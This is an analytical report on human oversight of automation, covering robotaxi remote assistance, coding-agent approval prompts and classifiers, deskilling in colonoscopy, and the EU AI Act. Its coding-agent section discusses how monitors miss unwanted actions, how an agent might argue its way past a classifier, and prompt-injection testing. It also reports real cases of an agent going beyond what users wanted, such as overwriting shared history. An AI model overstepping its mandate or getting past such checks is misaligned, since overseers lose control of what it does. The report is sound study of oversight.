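The companies gave commercial reasons for the European withdrawals, so the withdrawals are not evidence that drivers failed to take over safely. The maker of a level 3 car has to prove that the car can drive safely unaided and accept more of the blame if it cannot, yet owners could seldom use the feature. The cheaper systems that replace it require the driver to monitor the car again, which brings back the difficulties of keeping drivers attentive.

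### Who is responsible during the handover

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the takeover request a legal boundary. Before a car can count as self-driving, a company, usually its manufacturer, must take responsibility for how it drives. Regulators can fine that company or suspend the car's authorisation if the car drives unsafely or breaks traffic law. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding. They must still be fit to drive and remain responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition.

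After a takeover request, the immunity lasts until the user takes control or a period set when the car is authorised runs out, whichever comes first. The car must still be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond, so the company cannot escape its duties by issuing a request. A separate 2018 law covers compensation for injured people. The insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2025 the government was aiming to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

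The law needs a definite moment when responsibility passes to the driver, but a driver's understanding of the situation returns gradually. A user who takes the wheel after two seconds becomes responsible at once, perhaps before looking in a mirror. One who uses the whole period to look around keeps the immunity for longer and will probably drive better afterwards. If a crash happens just after an early takeover, a court may have to decide how much a careful driver could have noticed in those few seconds.

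## Remote assistance for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi cannot hand control back to a driver, because nobody is at the wheel and the passenger may be asleep or unable to drive. When its software cannot resolve a situation, the car contacts a person in an office, who may be thousands of miles away. That person can help in two different ways.

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the car over a radio link. In remote assistance, the car keeps control, and the person answers a question, confirms a plan or suggests a path. A January 2026 draft of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes the same distinction. A remote driver performs at least part of the driving in real time, while a remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice.

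The distinction between remote driving and remote assistance matters because video takes time to arrive. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car at 30 mph has moved four metres by the time its remote driver sees the image. A remote assistant can answer late without causing a collision, as long as the car keeps avoiding other traffic by itself.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate them, and most of the others gave similar answers. Tesla lets its staff drive a taxi at up to 10 mph as a last resort, starting from a standstill. Waymo, the largest American operator, has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had used the tool only in training. The companies' replies, and the resulting report by the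 Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), give these details:

| Company | Where the remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |
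| Motional | Las Vegas | No | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |

### From the request to the answer

Motional's reply describes a typical request. A car reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls, stops, and sends the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blockage. The car checks its surroundings again just before moving and stays put if something is in the way. If the assistant cannot solve the problem, Motional can send someone to the car.

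Waymo's cars also send requests when they could proceed without help, and the software resolves most of them before an agent answers. According to Waymo's reply, an answer takes seconds on average. The agent then returns to a common pool and may next help a car in another city.

Waymo's agents work only when there is something to decide. They do not have to watch a car that is driving normally, the task Uber's test operator in Tempe failed at, so the vigilance decrement is much less of a problem. But an agent still has to make sense of a street within seconds, without having seen what led up to the request, much like Bainbridge's operator called in by an alarm. Approving plans that are nearly always right could also become a habit, as pressing the warning button did for train drivers. Waymo assesses its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to hurry.

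All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. This safeguard should work well when the sensors can detect the danger, such as a cyclist about to enter the suggested path. It is weaker when the car needs help interpreting a sign or signal. According to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car that requests help because its software cannot interpret a scene has little basis for rejecting the answer. Bainbridge made a similar objection to having operators check a computer's decisions.

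### Cruise: a car that did not wait for help

Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but it ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi started to pull out of traffic, as it was programmed to do, and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

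Pulling over is often a sensible minimal risk manoeuvre, and the car could do it without human approval. A remote assistant would have had only seconds to discover that a woman was under the car. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported that the first short videos to reach the company's staff showed the collision but not the dragging. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision.

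The day after the crash, Cruise employees met city, state and federal officials. More than 100 people at the company already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. The employees did not mention it. They played or tried to play a video that showed it, but connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise had also left the dragging out of written reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty for this, and in a separate criminal case it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

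A log of requests for help would not reveal the error that led to the dragging, because the software reached a wrong conclusion without requesting help. To estimate how often cars fail to request help when they should, a company or regulator has to examine crashes, hard braking and samples of ordinary trips. A falling request rate is also hard to interpret, because the software may have improved or may be detecting fewer of its own mistakes. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent in 2026, and credits better lane-changing. This explanation is plausible, but the figures do not show how often its cars misjudged an obstacle without requesting help.

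### How many assistants a fleet needs

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. This ratio is rough because some vehicles are always parked and agents are certified for different tasks. Waymo treats its ratio as confidential, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles receive help.

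Waymo's published figures imply an upper limit on how much help its agents give. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the company provides about 400,000 paid trips in that time. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend an average of no more than about 1.8 minutes on each trip.

The number of assistants a fleet keeps busy depends on how often its vehicles send requests and how long each request takes:

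assistants busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

If 1,000 vehicles each send one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, about 8 assistants are busy on average. With ten requests per vehicle per hour, the average rises to about 83.

Suppose the company has 20 assistants on duty at a time, to be safe. As long as the requests are unrelated, such as one car's blocked lane and another's confusing roadworks, hundreds will rarely arrive at once. All 20 assistants would then be busy less than one time in a thousand, so after months of normal service, 20 would seem to be plenty.

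But if a shared cause such as a power cut makes every car send a request after every six minutes of driving, the 20 assistants can answer only 40 requests a minute. Just 240 moving cars would generate that many, so the other 760 would be standing still, waiting about 19 minutes for each answer. Averages from normal days can't be used to predict this, because requests on those days are unrelated to each other.

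### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

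A later filing with the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026), describes the sequence of events. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote assistance rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited for a reply at junctions where the signals were out, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

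Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo recorded 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition, in which a car stops for two minutes or more and cannot proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area during those hours, so several accounts are wrong to report 1,593 stalled cars. The total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

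The stalled cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026). The surge that left the cars stuck also overwhelmed Waymo's telephone line for emergency services, which was supposed to be the backup. City dispatchers called the line 31 times, and one of them waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

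Some robotaxis also blocked one another. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that someone may then have to free particular cars before others can move. This is difficult for a system that treats each request separately, because a car stuck behind another robotaxi can't move even if its own request is answered promptly.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. The evidence mostly supports him. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, though it does not say how many of these crossings an agent had confirmed. However, the rule that made a car wait for an answer was part of the design, and it did not allow for a long queue.

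Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should help in the next power cut, but it means relying more on the software to handle dark junctions. It also doesn't cover every event that could make many cars request help at once. After an earthquake, cars might send thousands of requests about rubble and closed roads, and the mobile network might fail. Waymo says that a car that loses its connection can find a place to pull over by itself. A car also needs to be able to do this, and to get clear of a junction, when its request has gone unanswered for a minute or two.

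At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Extra staff would help only if they were available within minutes. In the example above, the company would have to find more than 60 trained assistants before the streets filled up.

### One operator for several aircraft

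Developers of delivery drones and flying taxis also want one person to supervise several vehicles. NASA's Neogi, Graydon and colleagues argue in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that such an operator would work differently from both a pilot and an airline dispatcher, which raises different safety concerns. Current certification standards assume that a pilot uses the aircraft as a tool and is responsible for flying it safely.

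The NASA paper also qualifies the common claim that people are bad at monitoring, noting that the evidence shows they are poor *passive* monitors. This favours a system that contacts the operator when there is something to do. However, if the machine may act while a person remains responsible for the result, that person has to keep checking it, so each additional aircraft adds work even when nothing goes wrong.

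Pilots are also valuable because they can improvise. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 percent of them, and more than 45 percent of those malfunctions had no checklist or set procedure. An operator of several aircraft who had to improvise for one would have to leave the others unattended, and bad weather could endanger them all at once. Unlike a taxi, an aircraft also cannot stop and wait for an answer. NASA has funded simulations of a drone service delivering cookies, to study how monitoring depends on who has which information and when they check it. Neogi and colleagues call for more research on how changing the division of work affects how well people deal with unforeseen dangers.

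### Rules for remote staff

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they set licensing and training requirements for remote staff, as well as permit requirements. These apply to both test vehicles and vehicles in commercial service. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised.

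Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When officials close off an area, companies have two minutes to direct their vehicles to leave it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). They address the 53-minute phone wait, but the announced time limits do not cover the cars' own requests for help. A car waiting for an answer may be unable to leave when directed to.

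Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and Zoox says the exemption it operates under sets training and reporting requirements for its remote staff. Markey has announced a bill that would set standards for where assistants work, their qualifications and the signal delay, and would require companies to report more (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

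The reporting requirements could be the most useful part. Signals from Waymo's overseas centres take a tenth of a second longer than those from its American ones, which hardly matters to a stationary car that may wait minutes for an available agent. A regulator could learn more from each company's request rate and slowest response times than from this delay. It could also require a drill in which a large part of the fleet requests help at once, and measure how long the cars take to clear the road.

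## People checking current AI: coding agents and colonoscopy

An AI coding agent may ask a person for help far more often than a driverless taxi does. The agent writes software by itself, reading and editing files and running commands on the programmer's computer. Before running a command that could do damage, it can stop and ask the programmer for permission with an approval prompt. A programmer may answer dozens or even hundreds of these prompts in a day.

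Mitchell and colleagues point out that this programmer is using the agent to get work done while also judging whether each of its steps is safe. To answer a prompt properly, the programmer must track the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the command could affect. In the laboratory, people became complacent under similar conditions, when they had to monitor a machine while doing something else.

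### Permission for every command

Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent and attributed it to approval fatigue.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a programmer who studies each one will approve 97. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests. But a plan gives them more to object to, since a programmer may dislike a plan that is safe. Many users also avoid some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and about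 half of command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval.

A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who stops it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

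The company also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so an inattentive person adds little as a second check.

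Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the habit that train drivers form when they cancel one warning horn after another. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The group that had answered 50 or more prompts may have included more people who click quickly.

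Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because customers can give an agent longer tasks if they do not have to approve each step. The company also gives no false-alarm rate, so the detection rates do not show how well either side told dangerous commands from harmless ones. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so programmers working on a live database may read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and real users probably see a dangerous command much less often than once a session. The 13.6 percent is therefore a rough guide to practice, but even if real programmers caught three times that share, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

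### Letting a classifier approve

In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review, called auto mode, the default for Claude Code on its individual and team plans. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without any check. The classifier, a language model, reviews most other actions, such as running a shell command or contacting an outside service.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags the action, the classifier examines it again, reasoning step by step.

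Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The results show the usual trade-off between false alarms and misses:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the share of missed actions. The 17 percent miss rate represents about nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user's request as consent. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.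 The company concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who use auto mode may give the agent different work. The percentages could also differ because the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, even if the agent is equally dangerous in both.

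Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks. Most of the resistance in that test therefore came from the models themselves, so the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier adds.

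In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user is then like Bainbridge's operator, called in by an alarm, because the agent may have worked alone for hours and something has gone wrong repeatedly.

Mitchell and colleagues want designers to do more to keep people exercising their own judgement. They propose deliberate pauses at important points, displays that help users regain situation awareness, and staff rotation to limit fatigue. They also warn that poor oversight could feed back into training, since developers use people's responses to improve their models. Their position paper does not test whether these remedies work. Pausing at a few important decisions is at least consistent with Anthropic's figures, which show that users object to plans far more often than to single commands.

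### Code that passes the tests and is wrong

Even if every command is safe, the finished program may not do what the programmer asked for. Some errors crash the program or fail a test, but a silent defect triggers no alarm and passes the routine checks, so someone has to look for it without any sign that it exists.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people find such defects. The 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first solution was correct in one task, failed the automatic checks in another, and contained a silent defect in the third. The researchers varied the order between participants and told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

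One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but a participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They usually did not know when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

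Most of them had made some effort to check. The researchers followed all 71 tasks with silent defects to see where the checking went wrong:

| Step | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

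(Participants fixed two more defects in other ways.) The largest drop came between the first two steps. Many participants reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, they had the evidence on the screen but did not understand what it meant, like the drivers on the test track who looked straight at an obstacle and hit it.

For the same reason, it would be hard to monitor programmers the way cars monitor drivers. The participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and watches that recorded heart rate and breathing, but none of these measurements reliably separated those who found a defect from those who missed it. Time was a better guide, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also went longer without typing when they succeeded,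 presumably because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged reviewers by their activity could end up rewarding those who miss defects.

The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17 percent, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people briefly more careful. When the task with the silent defect came right after one that had failed the checks, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a correct solution came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. This would fit the laboratory finding that reliable performance quickly reduces checking. But the 11 tasks came from six people, and across the whole study participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

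The improvement in the second round may be more useful. Between rounds, the researchers showed participants which of their first three solutions had worked. Participants then did extra checks about as often as before, but they targeted the checks better and interpreted the results more accurately. Their confidence did not become more accurate. Every participant received this feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

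The results also depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75 percent of the defects in the billing task and only 8 percent in another. Two of every three initial solutions were wrong, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious than a programmer would have with a reliable agent. They also had little at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more if the work had mattered. The study shows that confident people can miss silent defects even after checking, but not how often this happens in professional software teams.

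### Colonoscopy without the AI

Using AI may also affect how well doctors perform without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's colon and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

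Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the AI arrived, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction.

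| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower than before. Inexperience does not explain the fall, since all 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

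But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture, and the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. The doctors were also busier, and hurrying could have lowered their detection rate, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking.

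The rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation. It found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI in only this study. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), published by Science Media Centre Spain.

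The detection rate on days with AI was only 25.3 percent, which makes the result harder to explain. An analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points, so if the patients were comparable, doctors using AI should have clearly exceeded the original 28.4 percent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials overstated the benefit, because doctors in the trials may also have become worse at working without AI. The same figures would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, and the study cannot show which explanation is right.

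Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have searched less thoroughly rather than become "deskilled". They had decades of practice and are unlikely to have lost the ability to recognise an adenoma in three months, during which they still did nearly half of their examinations unaided. An earlier experiment found that endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI, and this habit could carry over to days without it. The driver at Southall, who was used to a warning horn that was not working that day, may have been in a similar position. If doctors are only searching less thoroughly, a clear reminder that the aid is off may be enough, whereas lost skill would need retraining.

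### A second trial finds no loss

A Norwegian trial later looked for the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. (A polyp is any such growth, whether or not it is an adenoma.)

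| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection rate was significantly different after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the estimated change in the odds of detection ranged from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. A modest loss is therefore possible in this group, but one as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely.

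The two studies may be compatible, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone, which would fit a habit better than a lost skill. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital worried about a sudden breakdown, since its doctors would have been using the AI until the day before.

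The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Its measure leaves out small polyps, which may be the ones a less thorough search misses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The less experienced group also took about two years to complete the trial, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found that detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced and that doctors with high detection rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, called it a reassuring signal. Taken together, the evidence does not establish that AI makes doctors worse, but it gives hospitals a reason to test them without AI from time to time.

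### How a better checker can leave a weaker backup

A hospital or software company can decide how much unaided practice its staff get. Gan and Gan modelled this decision mathematically. In their model, an organisation has to catch errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. Skill fades unless the organisation provides practice or training, but practice makes the work slower than it would be with full automation.

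The model adds up three sources of evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error:

d′² = basic evidence + human skill + checker's evidence

The quantity d′, pronounced "d prime", measures how well people and checker together tell errors from sound work. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 percent of sound work, then:

share of errors detected = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and 1.645 is the value for a 5 percent false-alarm rate. When the checker fails, its evidence drops to zero, leaving only the basic evidence and human skill.

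Gan and Gan calculated what an organisation would do if it wanted to keep the total cost of errors, practice and training as low as possible. Two of their cases show the effect:

| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's evidence | 2.25 | 16 |
| Human skill the organisation keeps | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
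| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

These percentages come from a simulation and are not measured failure rates. The authors chose its input values, and a "period" has no fixed length.

The stronger checker leaves a weaker human backup because it makes human skill less useful on an ordinary day. Raising skill from 0.48 to 1.48 would increase detection by only about 0.2 percentage points when the stronger checker is working, but by about 16 points when it has failed. An organisation that expects few failures gives little weight to the larger gain, so it stops routine practice and keeps only a little training.

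Nobody in the model is careless or complacent, and the organisation bears all the consequences of its mistakes. Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with the stronger checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weaker checker. During failures, however, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage an error can do before the checker is working again.

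An organisation can limit the danger by requiring reviewers to have enough skill to catch at least half of the errors during any failure of the checker. In the simulation, this raises the costs of the organisation with the stronger checker by about 15 percent. Alternatively, reviewers can become more suspicious when the checker fails. If they wrongly hold up 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, the share of errors they catch at the start of a failure rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent with no extra skill.

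Promising to retrain people after a failure is not enough, because training takes time. Suppose staff lose 10 percent of their skill each period and new training starts to help only in the fourth period after the failure begins. To still have a skill level of 1 after three periods of loss, they must start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37. Minimum practice rules for pilots and reactor operators likewise serve to keep up their skills before a failure.

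The central result depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes. If experts gain more from a good checker than beginners do, a better checker could make skill more valuable. The model also assumes that the organisation knows when the checker has failed, and it leaves out automation bias. That omission matters because testers in the approval-prompt experiment approved 86 percent of the planted commands. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the testers probably had the skill to recognise most of them, and more training would not help much if people do not read the prompt.

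Gan and Gan cite the Polish colonoscopy study as the closest evidence for their concern, but accept that it cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or patients. They propose introducing a checker to different teams at randomly chosen times and regularly testing each team without it. Real errors may be too rare, so the researchers would plant known errors in work that someone has already verified. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, they could tell a strong reserve of skill from a weak one, but would need more cases or longer intervals to detect a decline.

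## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and in aviation's rules for AI

European law will soon require organisations such as hospitals to have someone oversee any high-risk AI they use. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name. Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The Act treats AI as high-risk if it serves certain purposes, such as selecting job applicants or assessing credit, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, including many medical devices. A coding agent does not count as high-risk merely because it could delete a database, so these rules mostly do not cover approval prompts.

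### Later dates and an unfinished standard

The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. It left the Act's general application date unchanged, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) explains, but postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until someone changes their design significantly, so some could run for years without meeting Article 14.

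The Act leaves the technical detail to European standards. If a provider follows them, the law presumes its system complies, although a court can decide otherwise. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. Their draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still unfinished when the European Commission proposed the postponement that November.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) warned that such standards might not hold up in court, because Article 14 gives their writers so little indication of how effective oversight has to be. Providers can meanwhile consult the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, but following it does not give them the same presumption of conformity.

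### Article 14, duty by duty

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider has to build in suitable measures or specify ones for the deployer to carry out. As far as the circumstances require, these must enable the overseer to do six things:

| The overseer must be able to | What the provider has to supply | What the Act leaves unmeasured |
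|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | Information about where it works and where it fails | How much the overseer has understood |
| Monitor it and deal with anomalies | A way to see faults and unexpected behaviour | The share of faults people notice, and how soon |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Warnings, training material or design features | Whether awareness changes what people do |
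| Interpret the output correctly | Suitable tools and methods, where they exist | How often people misread the output |
| Ignore, override or reverse the output | A working way to do so | How often people override, and whether they are right |
| Intervene or stop the system | A stop button or similar procedure that leads to a safe state | Whether anyone would use it in time |

The stop button is the most concrete of these requirements, because an inspector can press it and see whether the system halts safely. That tests the equipment but not the person overseeing it. Uber's test car in Tempe had a working brake pedal, but its operator was looking at her phone. Some systems, such as aircraft in flight, also have no safe way to halt.

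The override duty is harder to check. As with approval prompts, a high acceptance rate does not show whether the overseer is paying attention, so an inspector needs test cases with known right answers. Supplying a tool for interpreting outputs also does not ensure that people interpret them correctly, as the study of silent defects in code showed. Sterz and colleagues add that Article 14 mentions outputs but not inputs. A loan officer may understand a risk score without knowing that the system calculated it from another customer's records.

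The duty on automation bias is the strangest, because it concerns the overseer's awareness. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this duty will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness is probably not enough, since explaining automation bias to participants in Skitka's study reduced only one of its two kinds of error. A provider might therefore satisfy the duty with a paragraph in the manual without reducing the other kind.

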